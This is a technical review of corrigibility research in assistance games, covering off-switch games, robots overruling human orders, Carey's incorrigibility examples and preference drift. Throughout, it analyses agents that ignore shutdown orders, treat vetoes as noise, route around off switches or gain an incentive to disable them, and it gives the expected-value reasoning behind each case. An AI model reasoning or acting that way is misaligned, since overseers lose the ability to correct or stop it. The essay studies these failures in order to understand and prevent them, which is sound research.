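Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, *a* and *b*. Action *a* is worth −1 to the principal each time the agent carries it out, and *b* is worth +1, but the agent doesn't know either value. In each round it can propose an action, carry one out, do nothing, or switch itself off permanently. It proposes *a*, and the principal tells it to switch off. In a one-round game, it would have no reason to refuse. But here there are 99 rounds left, and it has learned only that *a* is bad. If it thinks there is even a 10% chance that *b* is worth +1, then doing nothing for the rest of this round and proposing *b* in the next is worth 0.1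 × 99 = 9.9, while switching off is worth 0. The agent therefore ignores the order to switch off, even though the principal is perfectly rational and the agent believes what the principal has told it about *a*.

Letting the principal also say "wait" fixes this example. The principal was using the switch to mean "don't do that" because there was no other way to say it. With the new option, a rational principal will say "wait" to *a* and save the switch for cases where nothing the agent could do is worthwhile, so the agent gains nothing by resisting the switch. But this requires the principal to know whether the agent has anything better to offer, which is a strong assumption when there are more than two actions.

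Mistakes by the principal matter more as the agent becomes more confident. Suppose an action is worth +10 or −10, and the principal judges it correctly 90% of the time. An agent that is 60% sure the action is good will accept a veto, because the veto lowers its confidence to 14%. An agent that starts out 95% sure will still be 68% sure after a veto, and going ahead is still worth about 3.6 on average. A second veto would lower its confidence to 19%, and it would stop. An agent that starts out 99.9% sure would stop only after four vetoes.

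So repeating an objection can help the principal, provided there is time to object more than once and the agent treats each objection as independent evidence. If the agent attributes the first veto to a lasting misunderstanding by the principal, it will learn very little from hearing the same veto again.

People are also more likely to make mistakes when they judge a long plan all at once. The agent could ask about one small step at a time, but this takes up a lot of the principal's attention. If each question lowers the principal's payoff by 0.05, asking about every step of a 200-step plan would lower it by 10. If the plan is worth less than that, the principal would be better off without the help.

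When one answer is useful for many rounds, the agent has more reason to ask early and less reason to ask later. Suppose an action is worth either +1 or −1 in every round, the agent is 95% sure that it is worth +1, and asking a question reduces the total reward by 0.5. In a single round, asking prevents an expected loss of only 0.05, so the agent shouldn't ask. Over 100 rounds, asking at the start prevents an expected loss of 5, so it should. Once it has a reliable answer, it never needs to ask again unless the principal's preferences can change, which the standard model rules out.

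Some of these failures are worse than others. The agent that refuses to switch off after its principal rejects *a* is not corrigible by the usual definition, but it drops *a*, does nothing for the rest of the round and then asks about something else. An agent that skips a question because it is fairly sure of the answer may still stop when told to. It may be more useful to treat corrigibility as a matter of degree and ask how much harm an approximately corrigible agent could do. The agent that is 95% sure is more worrying because it carries out an action its principal has just vetoed. Nobody would want an assistant that asks permission for every movement, but even a looser standard of corrigibility would have to exclude that agent.

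### When the agent overrules an order

Milli and colleagues study how learning affects obedience. In their model, a person gives a robot an order at every step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot doesn't know the person's preference parameter θ but can learn about it from the orders. The reward for an action is the sum of its features, weighted by θ. For most of the paper, Milli and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't affect which situation comes next, so the robot has no reason to experiment.

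"Should Robots Be Obedient?" compares a robot that always obeys with one that estimates θ and does whatever is best according to its estimate. The second robot's autonomy advantage is the extra reward it earns over the first. If its model is correct, a robot that uses its average belief about θ never does worse in expectation than the obedient robot. The two behave identically only if the person never makes mistakes.

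In the tea and coffee example, suppose the principal now gives orders, and 80% of them are for the drink they really want. A robot that always obeys earns 0.8 per drink on average. A robot that starts with no idea which drink the principal prefers will follow the first order. But after two orders for coffee, an order for tea still leaves the odds at 4:1 in favour of coffee, so the robot makes coffee. Once it knows the principal's preference, it earns 1 per drink and follows only the 80% of orders that are correct.

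Milli and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A robot whose estimate converges on the true θ eventually follows an order only when the order is the best choice. In their simulations, which have 10 actions and 10 features, obedience falls and the autonomy advantage rises as the robot learns. When the person is less reliable, the advantage eventually becomes larger but takes longer to develop, because the person's orders are worse evidence about θ.

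How obedient the robot is at first depends on how it estimates θ. One option is the maximum likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the orders so far most probable, regardless of which values seemed likely beforehand. After one order, this is normally a θ for which the order was correct, so the robot obeys. Milli and colleagues show that this robot will follow the first order if at least one robot that acts on an estimate of θ would. A robot that uses its average belief about θ might refuse even the first order if its prior is strongly against that order.

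The maximum likelihood robot also behaves the same way if it is wrong about how reliable the person is. The error multiplies all of its estimated weights by the same factor, which doesn't change which action is best. The theoretically optimal robot, which uses its average belief, is more fragile because the error changes how much the orders count relative to its prior, and this can change what it does.

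Neither robot can follow an order that makes no sense in its model. Suppose three actions each have two features, with values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the weights on the features add up to more than zero, the third action is best, and if they add up to less than zero, the first is. The middle action is never better than both of the others, so a robot that takes the action it estimates is best will not choose it, however often the person orders it. The person may be making a mistake, but they may also care about something other than these two features.

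Milli and colleagues test this by giving the maximum likelihood robot the wrong number of features. When features are missing, the robot is less obedient than it should be, and it can do worse than a robot that always obeys. For example, a robot that knows about taste but not caffeine will treat an evening order for decaf as a mistake and serve regular coffee. When the robot has irrelevant features, it is more obedient than it would be with the correct features, because it has more ways to explain an order. It still does better than the obedient robot, and it eventually learns that the extra features don't matter. They conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

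They also propose a way for the robot to detect that features are missing. The robot obeys all of its first ten orders and checks how many it would have chosen to follow if each were the only order it had received. With an adequate set of features, it should have chosen to follow nearly all of them. If it wouldn't have, it keeps obeying every order. In simulations, a robot with this test did better than the ordinary maximum likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

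This is a modest version of the self-doubt advocated on Arbital, since the robot stops relying on its own estimate when people's orders don't fit its model. But the doubt comes from a rule the designers added, not from the robot's uncertainty about θ. The robot also runs the test only once, on its first ten orders, so it would miss a feature the person started to care about later.

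## How a wrong model of the person can block correction

An agent in an assistance game starts with a list of goals its principal might have and a rule for how each goal would show up in the principal's actions. If either is wrong, the agent may ignore a correction even while doing its best to help. A co-author of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for alignment research), describes an agent convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it may attribute the request to a bias against admitting to plain tastes.

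### When the right goal is not on the list

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studies agents whose programmers have made a mistake in the reward function. In the standard game, the agent doesn't know θ but does know R, the rule that turns θ into rewards. In Carey's games, the agent has the right rule 90% of the time and a rule with a sign error 10% of the time, and it always treats its rule as correct.

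The principal's θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one:

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value (2 − 52θ) | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value by the faulty rule (2 + 52θ) | 2 | 54 |

The principal tells the agent which action to take, and the agent then decides whether to obey. An agent with the right rule learns θ from the order and obeys. An agent with the faulty rule takes the risky action whatever the principal says, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In 5% of cases, the rule is faulty and θ = 1, and the result is a loss of 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Even with the best possible orders, the average payoff is −1.05, so the principal would do better never to switch the agent on.

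Carey then adds an off switch. Before the risky action takes effect, the principal can order the agent to shut down, which is worth 0. The faulty agent ignores the order. It assumes that the principal orders the best action more than 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random. By its rule, shutting down is never the best action, so the agent concludes that the order was picked at random. A random shutdown order is equally likely whether θ is 0 or 1, so the agent learns nothing about θ from it.

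This case is worse than that of the overconfident agent, which needed four vetoes before it stopped but treated each one as some evidence against its plan. Carey's faulty agent could receive the shutdown order a thousand times without changing its belief. It isn't overconfident about θ, since it starts out at 50:50, but its uncertainty doesn't cover the part of its model that is wrong.

The theorems about the off-switch game and about obedience still hold, because they assume that the agent's belief about θ is the correct one given the evidence. Carey's agent has the wrong reward function, so its belief may not converge on the truth however much it observes. Carey and Everitt later proved that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should if four conditions hold. The agent must know the person's values for certain from its observations, its decision to shut down must take effect, the person must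 never ask for an unnecessary shutdown, and the agent must know everything the person has observed. An agent with a faulty reward function cannot meet the first condition.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* replies that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly. It adds that, as far as its co-author knows, Hadfield-Menell and the other originators of CIRL never believed that it solved corrigibility in the presence of such errors. That may be a fair account of what they claimed, but it doesn't answer Carey's main point. If an off switch works only when the designers got the prior and the reward function exactly right, it will fail in the cases where they are most likely to need it.

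*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argued, or a bug, as Carey did. It can be either, depending on whether the agent's model of the person is right. An agent that overrules a correction because its model is wrong does the same calculation as an agent with the right model that overrules a slip, and both expect to benefit the person. The agent therefore can't tell from the calculation which case it is in.

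### Noticing that no goal fits

An agent might be able to detect that something is missing from its list. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) considers a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay further from her. The robot's list includes goals about its distance from the table but none about its distance from her. An ordinary learner picks the goal on the list that best fits the push, so it learns something about the table that she didn't mean.

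Their robot instead checks how well *any* of its goals explains the push, by estimating β, the reliability parameter in the Boltzmann model, anew from each correction. If even the best goal explains the push badly, the estimate of β is low and the robot learns little. In the tea and coffee example, one reach for coffee moves the agent's belief from 0.5 to 0.80 when β is 1.39, but only to 0.52 when β is 0.1. In a user study with a robot arm, this method reduced unintended learning.

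*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the method to demonstrations and describes what may be its biggest limitation. A list that lacks the right goal can still explain a person's behaviour fairly well, and the robot then mistakes the effect of the missing goal for slight noise in that behaviour. For example, if a person orders decaf in the evening and regular coffee the rest of the day, a robot that knows about taste but not caffeine might treat the decaf order as noise.

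An agent can learn less from the person and still resist correction. If Carey's faulty agent trusted its principal's orders less, it would still take the risky action, because it would follow its own faulty rule instead. Low confidence makes an agent safer only if its designers make it respond suitably, such as by stopping or obeying.

Under the check that Milli and colleagues proposed, the robot obeys its first ten orders and keeps obeying if its model can't account for them. But Carey describes an error that this check would miss. Suppose the principal keeps ordering a good action, but the robot's software can't tell it apart from a bad one, and the robot performs the bad one whenever it decides to take either. According to its records, the robot predicts every order perfectly, so it passes the check and keeps performing the bad action indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down,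 the robot never shuts down.

### A switch that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs

Since any check might itself contain a mistake, Carey considers taking the decision away from the agent. If the agent is hard-wired to shut down when told to, the principal can expect to gain again. For example, the principal can always order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one. The principal then gets 1 with a working agent and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

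The faulty agent still expects to gain from staying on, however, so it will avoid the switch if it can. Carey's remaining games give it a route to the risky action that doesn't pass through the state where the switch works. The figures of 100 and 0.01 in this table come from the 2018 version of Carey's paper:

| Design | What a faulty agent does | Result for the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores it | Loss |
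| Agent is hard-wired to obey | Shuts down | Gain |
| Hard-wired, with a way round the switch | Goes round it | Loss |
| The same, with a reward of 100 for shutting down | Shuts down | 0 |
| The same, with shutdown paying what carrying on would, and a cost of 0.01 for going round | Shuts down | Gain |
| The same, with a gain of 0.01 for going round | Goes round the switch | Loss |

The reward of 100 fails because a working agent also shuts itself down to get it, without doing anything useful. Utility indifference instead gives the agent exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on. In the simple version that Carey tests, this leaves the agent with no strong preference about the switch, so a trivial side effect determines what it does with the switch. For example, an agent could plausibly gain 0.01 by finding another use for the switch's parts.

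Carey proposes a shutdown module small and simple enough for people to verify its code rigorously. The module should be able to override the agent's actions. The agent should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it, and should have some small incentive to keep it. These properties should hold even if the designers have made mistakes in the prior, the reward function or the list of actions.

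The main attraction of this approach is that it requires much less than an error-free model of human values. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such systems in the CIRL framework, but doesn't construct one in the paper. Verifying the module's code would establish only that the module can override the agent. Whether the agent has an incentive to keep the module depends on the agent's reward function, which may be wrong. In the last row of the table, the agent never goes near the switch, even though the switch works perfectly.

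### When the agent reads too little into an action

An agent can include the right goal among those it considers and still fail to recognise it. This happens in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block game, where the person and the robot each have one block left to place. One target, the wide shape, needs both blocks at the side, and the other, the tall shape, needs a block on top. Each correctly placed block earns 1 point and each wrongly placed block loses 1.

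Suppose the person wants the wide shape and the robot's belief in it is b = 0.2. A robot that reads actions literally expects a block at the side every time from someone who wants the wide shape, and half the time from someone who wants the tall one. When the person places a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives the robot a new belief in the wide shape of

b · 1 / (b · 1 + (1 − b) · ½) = 2b/(1 + b).

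With b = 0.2, this is 0.33. The robot still estimates that the tall shape is twice as likely, so it puts its block on top and completes that shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the limit of 2b/(1 + b) an inference ceiling. When b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below one half, and no move by the person can prevent the wrong structure, because starting on top also leads to the tall shape.

A ceiling of this kind appears whenever all the best moves for the true goal are also good moves for some other goal. If there are k best moves for the true goal and m for the other, seeing one of the shared moves multiplies the odds on the true goal by at most m/k. In the block game k is 1 and m is 2, so the odds go from 1:4 to 1:2. If the two goals have the same best moves, the odds don't change. In a longer task, the person might be able to repeat the signal until the robot worked out the goal, but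 here the robot's next block is the last.

### Reading an action as a message

The remedy is for the robot to assume that the person chooses actions partly to inform it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea from research on how people teach each other. It calls the person's behaviour *pedagogic* when the person considers what the robot will learn from it, and the robot's interpretation *pragmatic* when the robot allows for this, as a listener does when working out why a speaker chose one phrase over another.

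Waiting can be a signal, as in Malik and colleagues' cooking task. In one of Fisac and colleagues' examples, the robot wrongly believes that the person wants salad, and she tries to correct it by waiting instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot works out from this that she wants soup, but a literal robot that sees the same moves does not.

In a version with four recipes and fairly reliable simulated people (β = 5), pragmatic robots paired with people who taught them made the right dish 97% of the time. Robots using ordinary IRL, paired with people who ignored what the robot was learning, succeeded 46% of the time. When people acted almost at random (β = 1), the success rates were 29% and 24%, so teaching helped little.

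Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task to find a pair of behaviours that fit each other, which is impractical for large problems. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replace this with four steps of reasoning about imagined players. With b = 0.2 in the block game, the steps are as follows:

1. The robot imagines a person who builds alone. They place a block at the side if they want the wide shape, and choose either place at random if they want the tall one.
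2. It imagines a literal robot that expects such a person and makes its own choices with some noise (β = 1 in this example). After a block at the side, the literal robot's belief in the wide shape is 0.33. It usually puts its own block on top, but puts it at the side 34% of the time. After a block on top, it is certain of the tall shape and puts its block at the side 88% of the time.
3. It imagines a person who knows that they are working with this literal robot. If they want the wide shape, a block at the side is worth 0.68 on average and a block on top −0.24. If they want the tall shape, a block at the side is worth 1.32 and a block on top 1.76.
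4. The real robot assumes that it is working with the person from step 3. That person places a block at the side only if they want the wide shape, and on top only if they want the tall one. The robot can therefore infer the goal from a single move and complete the right shape.

The reasoning works only because the imagined robot in step 2 sometimes makes mistakes. If it always made its best move, someone who wanted the tall shape would get it whichever block they placed, and someone who wanted the wide shape would never get it. Neither would have a reason to prefer either move, so a block at the side would again be ambiguous.

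### What the one-step guarantee requires

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that these four steps produce an optimal pair of strategies under three conditions.

- The signals must be disjoint. Each goal needs at least one best move in step 3, and none of its best moves can also be a best move for another goal.
- Signalling must be free. After the signal, the person and the robot must still be able to do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.
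- The result holds in the limit of full rationality, where both players almost always choose the best move.

A simple procedure can check the first two conditions, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of moves available to each player. Many games fail the check. In the paperclip and staple example, the principal has only three moves to signal infinitely many values of θ, and one of the useful signals reduces the reward by 0.02. When one move is the best signal for several goals, the robot can narrow down the goal but can't identify it in one step. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave such games to future work.

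The condition about rationality also matters. With the numbers used above, a person with β = 5 who places a block at the side raises the robot's belief in the wide shape from 0.2 to 0.71, and the robot builds the right structure. If the person has β = 1, the belief rises only to 0.31, which is below the literal robot's ceiling, and the robot builds the wrong structure again.

The pragmatic robot is corrigible only in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's narrow sense that the person can steer it to any goal on its list in one step. This wouldn't help someone who wanted a third shape that the robot had never considered. This kind of corrigibility also assumes that the person's goal stays fixed. In the limiting case, one move makes the robot certain of the goal, and Bayes' rule can't revise that certainty if the person then changes their mind.

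### People who are not teaching

A robot that expects people to communicate through their actions may see messages where there are none. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that watches someone walk along a pavement and initially thinks it equally likely that the grass is allowed or off limits. A literal robot assumes that people act without thinking about the robot, and that those allowed on the grass still use the pavement half the time, so it raises its belief that the grass is off limits to 2/3. A pragmatic robot expects people to walk on the grass whenever they can, to show that this is allowed, so it concludes that the grass is definitely off limits, even if the person happened to prefer the pavement that day.

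Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff, a literal robot with a teaching person does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal person. A teaching person acts to improve on what a literal person would achieve with a literal robot, so they do at least as well with that robot. And a literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal person, so replacing it with a pragmatic robot can't improve the result.

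The block game shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 20% of people want the wide shape, the robot knows this, and everyone otherwise acts perfectly rationally. The robot then builds the wrong shape this often:

| | Person teaches | Person acts as if building alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 0% | 40% |
| Literal robot | 20% | 20% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it fails everyone who wants the wide one. The pragmatic robot fails half of the people who want the tall shape but don't teach, because that half happen to place their block at the side. The pragmatic robot is better only if more than half of people teach. If just 5% of people want the wide shape, that threshold rises to about 90%.

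Milli and Dragan tested the two kinds of robot on data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Sixty people, recruited online, moved through grids with three colours of tile, each of which could be safe or dangerous. Some were paid only for their own score. Others were told that a learner would see their route and that they would also be paid for the learner's score. The robots then had to work out from the routes which of the eight possible combinations of safe and dangerous colours was the true one.

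As the theorem predicts, a pragmatic robot paired with people who weren't teaching did significantly worse than a literal robot paired with people who were. More surprisingly, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one when both were paired with people who were trying to teach, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. The pragmatic robot did better in simulations where the teachers behaved exactly as its model predicted, so the problem was that real teachers differed from the model.

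Part of the explanation is that people teach in different ways, and some hardly teach at all. The literal model described 30% of the would-be teachers better than the teaching model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixed population, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But this drop wasn't enough to reverse their ranking, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

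A model that predicts people's behaviour better doesn't necessarily help a robot infer their goals. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a mixed model that fitted the teachers' behaviour much better, but the robot did no better at inferring their goals. They also prove that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring goals. If only one goal could lead to a certain move, the robot will identify that goal correctly even if its model is badly wrong about how often people make the move. To infer goals well, the model mostly needs to be right about moves that could serve several goals, and these may contribute little to its overall accuracy.

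Even a person who wants to teach may use a different code from the one in the robot's model. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for blue is the obvious convention, but pressing blue for red works equally well if both sides expect it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's procedure chooses a convention by starting from what someone would do alone, which seems a sensible default, but it doesn't guarantee that the person will choose the same one.

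Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that pragmatic robots respond more strongly to what people do, regardless of how accurate the robot's model of them is. They argue that this gives people more control over the outcome and counteracts the overconfidence of literal robots. They don't dispute the theorem, which is about how well the person and the robot do together, but they propose a different standard based on whether any available action would get the person what they want.

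By that standard the pragmatic robot is clearly better in the block game. Someone who knows its convention can get either shape, whereas even someone who knows exactly how the literal robot works can't get the wide shape from it. But people gain this control only by learning the convention, and until then a careless move can make the robot confidently pursue the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculated their results for the block game and did not test whether people pick up the convention without being told. Milli and Dragan suggest instead building simpler robots that people find easier to teach.

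## Following a preference that changes on its own

An agent that assumes its principal's goal is fixed takes as long to unlearn the goal as it spent learning it. Suppose the principal in the tea and coffee example wants coffee for 100 mornings and reaches for the right tin on 80 of them. The agent has then seen 60 more reaches for coffee than for tea, which puts the odds on coffee at 4⁶⁰ to 1. If the principal then comes to prefer tea, about 80% of reaches will be for tea, so coffee's lead will shrink by an average of 0.6 reaches a morning. On average, the agent needs another 100 mornings to return to even odds, and it keeps making coffee until then.

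Preference drift is a change in what the principal wants that the agent did not cause. An agent can follow such a change much faster if its model allows for drift.

### Letting the goal move

In the standard game, the probability that θ changes at the next step is zero. The simplest fix is to replace that zero with a small number H. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the exact way to update a belief when there are two possibilities and the truth switches between them with a fixed probability H at each step. They were studying how people interpret noisy signals, but the same mathematics applies to a person's changing preference between two hot drinks.

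The update has two steps. Overnight, the agent allows for a change, so a belief b in coffee becomes

b(1 − H) + (1 − b)H.

In the morning, the agent sees a reach and applies Bayes' rule as before. If H is 2%, even an agent that was certain of coffee last night starts the day only 98% sure. If each reach is 4:1 evidence for the drink reached for, the agent's belief in coffee at the start of the day levels off at about 97.4%, however many days in a row it sees a reach for coffee.

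Three reaches for tea in a row are then enough to reverse the agent's belief that the person prefers coffee. Its confidence falls from 97.4% to 90% after the first, 66% after the second and 32% after the third. The belief reverses this quickly mostly because the agent's confidence is capped. A fixed-goal agent would also change its mind after three reaches for tea if it started 97.4% sure, but after 100 mornings of coffee it is far more confident than that.

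The order of the evidence now matters too. If the goal is fixed, an agent that has seen five reaches for coffee and two for tea is 98.5% sure of coffee, regardless of their order. With H at 2%, it is 98% sure if the two reaches for tea came first and 65% sure if they came last. The effect of any one reach on the log-odds shrinks by at least 4% each morning, so it falls by at least half in 17 mornings. A reach from a year ago has practically no influence left, whereas the standard agent weighs it the same as this morning's.

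*Dissociable encoding of evolving beliefs and momentary belief updates* points out that evidence against a firm belief also has more effect than evidence for it. A tenth reach for coffee in a row barely changes the odds on coffee, while a first reach for tea lowers them from about 37:1 to about 8:1 by the next morning.

### The price is false alarms

A principal who has never stopped wanting coffee still reaches for the wrong tin 20% of the time. Sooner or later they will do it three times running, and the agent will make tea. The next table compares how long such a run takes to appear after a real change and how long it takes to appear by accident:

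| Assumed chance of change each morning | Highest possible confidence before a reach | Reaches for tea in a row that reverse the belief | Average wait for such a run after a real change to tea | Average wait for such a run from a steady coffee drinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 5 | 10 mornings | 3,905 mornings |
| 2% | 98% | 3 | 4.8 mornings | 155 mornings |
| 10% | 90% | 2 | 2.8 mornings | 30 mornings |
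| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1.25 mornings | 5 mornings |

(Other patterns, such as four reaches for tea in five mornings, can also reverse the belief, so the true waits are somewhat shorter in both cases.)

At 2%, the agent notices a real change within about five mornings instead of 100, but it also has a false alarm about every five months. The false alarm is usually brief, because a single reach for coffee the next morning brings the belief back to 66%. This tradeoff seems good for drinks, but it would be worse if acting on the wrong belief even once did lasting damage.

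At H = 0, the agent gives all the evidence equal weight, as in the standard assistance game. At H = 50%, it ignores everything except the latest reach, which comes close to plain obedience. *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal are related to psychosis* compared volunteers with both rules on a task with hidden changes. About 77% did better than the first rule and 88% better than the second, so most people do something in between.

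Glaze and colleagues found that the trade-off between noticing changes and ignoring noise is most severe when each piece of evidence is weak and nearly disappears when the evidence is strong. An agent whose principal reached for the right tin 99% of the time could notice a change quickly with few false alarms.

The agent also needs a value for H. In one of Glaze and colleagues' experiments, people had to say which of two triangles was producing a series of stars. The source switched between the triangles at a rate that the experimenters changed from block to block without telling participants. The rates that best explained people's choices were strongly correlated with the true rates (r = 0.72), though people adapted imperfectly. An agent could learn a rate in the same way, but only after several changes. If the principal's taste changes on 2% of mornings, there will be about seven changes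 in the first year. If it changes once every few years, the agent will have to rely on the rate its designers chose.

### People do not change at a constant rate

A fixed 2% chance of switching is a crude model of a person, because someone who is getting tired of coffee becomes more likely to switch with every cup. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier inverse reinforcement learning methods in which the chance of switching depends only on the current goal. Such methods miss switches that build up through experience, such as those due to fatigue or satiation. An agent that assumes a constant rate will overestimate the chance of a switch just after a change and underestimate it after a long run of coffee.

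Preferences can also recur. A principal might drink tea every summer and coffee every winter. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey systems that adapt by using the history in their input, without retraining, and distinguish abrupt, gradual and recurring change. Under recurring change, old evidence can become misleading and later become useful again. The two-step update handles this badly because it discounts last summer's reaches along with everything else, so it has to relearn the switch to tea every June.

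One way to avoid choosing a model of change is to keep learning indefinitely. Many learning algorithms take smaller steps as evidence accumulates, so their estimates eventually settle. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) keeps the step size constant, so the estimate can follow a reward function that jumps at unpredictable times. The algorithm has no access to the rule that governs the jumps, and the paper uses that rule only to analyse how well the algorithm keeps up. The step size involves the same trade-off as H: larger steps follow changes sooner but also follow more of the noise.

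All of these methods assume that the new preference is one the agent already considered possible. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) replaces θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during a conversation. For example, a shopping assistant's reward is the number of current goals it satisfies, and a goal disappears once the right item is in the cart. This suits people who think of new goals as they go along. But the possible goals now include anything a person can put into words, and the standard methods for solving POMDPs no longer apply.

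### Does drift keep an agent asking?

An agent that assumes human preferences are fixed loses its reason to ask as it learns them. If preferences keep changing, there is always something new to learn, but a small calculation (an illustration, not a published result) suggests that this only partly keeps the agent deferential over time.

Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10 to a rational principal, and its value flips with probability 2% each morning. The agent asks today and learns that the value is +10. It then gets no news for k mornings. The value may have flipped and flipped back, so the probability that it now differs from the last answer is

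p = (1 − 0.96ᵏ)/2,

where 0.96 is 1 − 2 × 0.02. Acting without asking is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p on average. Asking first is worth 10(1 − p), because the principal will veto the action if it has become bad. The advantage of asking is therefore 10p:

| Mornings since the last answer | Chance that the answer is out of date | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 6 | 11% | 1.1 |
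| 10 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 50 | 44% | 4.4 |

The values in the last column rise towards 5 because the preference drifts. If the preference were fixed, they would all be zero after the first reliable answer. If asking carries a penalty of 1, an agent that considers only the present decision will first ask on the sixth morning, and the count of mornings restarts after every answer.

It would do better to ask sooner, because an answer is also useful on the mornings that follow. *Markov decision processes with observation costs* (2022) uses the same reasoning to work out how often to inspect equipment that may have worn out since the last inspection. Asking every sixth morning gives an average loss of 0.64 a morning, counting both the questions and the mistakes made in between. Asking every third morning reduces this to 0.53, the lowest average for any regular interval.

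This is an improvement on an agent that asks once and never again, but it depends on the agent having no other source of information. An agent that watches its principal reach for a tin every morning starts the day about 97.4% sure of the principal's preference. Asking is then worth only about 0.26, so at a cost of 1 the agent never asks as long as the reaches stay consistent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a more serious warning about their off-switch game, in which the principal's decision is the agent's only source of information. If the agent had another source, it might have an incentive to disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

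The argument from fully updated deference applies in full when the agent has a confident forecast of the principal's changing preferences instead of a fixed estimate. Asking is valuable only while the agent is unsure what the principal wants *now*. Suppose it has concluded that the principal always switches to tea on 1 June. It thinks it knows when the preference will change and to what, so it has nothing to ask. If the principal orders coffee on 2 June, the agent may well treat the order as a slip.

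Drift doesn't add any goals to the agent's list either. Carey's agent with the faulty reward rule would still ignore a shutdown order even if θ switched between its two values every day.

### Drift and actions that cannot be undone

Accepting a permanent shutdown is also a much larger concession than asking about a drink, and drift can make an agent *less* willing to accept it. Suppose an action is worth −1 today, with a 2% chance each round that its value flips between −1 and +1. The agent knows today's value for certain, 99 rounds remain, and asking carries no penalty. If the agent stays on, does nothing harmful and proposes the action in every later round, its expected total is about 37.7, because the principal will approve the action whenever they have come to want it. Switching off permanently yields 0. The agent therefore has a reason to resist a shutdown order even though it knows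 exactly what the principal wants today.

Letting the principal say "wait" helps here too, but the agent would then treat an actual shutdown order as a mistake. Making the shutdown reversible removes this particular incentive, because the principal loses nothing they might want later.

Drift in a principal's preferences doesn't automatically make an agent more careful about irreversible actions, even though the principal may later want back what the agent has destroyed. *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal* (Mayer, 2024) tested this on very small maps with two or four locations. The principal's goal moved around the map, and the robot could permanently remove routes between locations. When the principal acted optimally, the robot rarely did anything irreversible. When the principal acted randomly or only approximately optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions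 as the goal moved more often. Real people are more like these imperfect principals, but games this small can't show how larger systems would behave.

### A game with no model of the drift

The calculations so far give the agent a correct rate of change and a correct rule for reading the principal's actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask what an agent can achieve with neither. Their online assistance game lasts T rounds. Before it begins, an imaginary player called nature writes down the principal's preference for every round, θ⁽¹⁾ to θ⁽ᵀ⁾, in any pattern at all. Then in each round:

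1. The principal sees the current preference and acts.
2. The agent sees the principal's action, but not the preference, and responds.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on the two actions and the preference.

The agent also sees how large the reward was, which is more than it learns in the standard game, but it doesn't find out what other responses would have earned. The principal knows the preference and so can work out the reward for every combination of actions.

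Because nature can choose any sequence, no agent can be guaranteed a good score in absolute terms. The goal is instead to have low *assistance regret*. To calculate it, take the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same T rounds, and subtract what the principal and agent actually earned:

max over (π_H, π_A) of Σ r(π_H, π_A; θ⁽ᵗ⁾) − Σ r(actual play in round t).

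π_H is a rule that tells the principal which action to take for each preference, and π_A is a rule that tells the agent how to respond to each action. Together these rules form a code. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so the principal and agent eventually do about as well as if they had agreed on the best code at the start.

In this benchmark, the code is fixed, but the preference can change any number of times. If the principal wants tea and coffee on alternate mornings, the code "reach for what you want, and I'll make it" is right every time. An agent with low regret can therefore follow very rapid changes, as long as the principal can signal them.

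### What the benchmark leaves out

The best fixed code may still be poor. Suppose there are three drinks but the principal has only two signals. From January to June they want tea half the time and coffee half the time, and from July to December they want cocoa half the time and coffee half the time. A fixed code can produce only two drinks, so it gets at most 75% of mornings right. A pair that changed its code in July would get all of them right. An agent with zero regret could therefore still make the wrong drink on a quarter of mornings.

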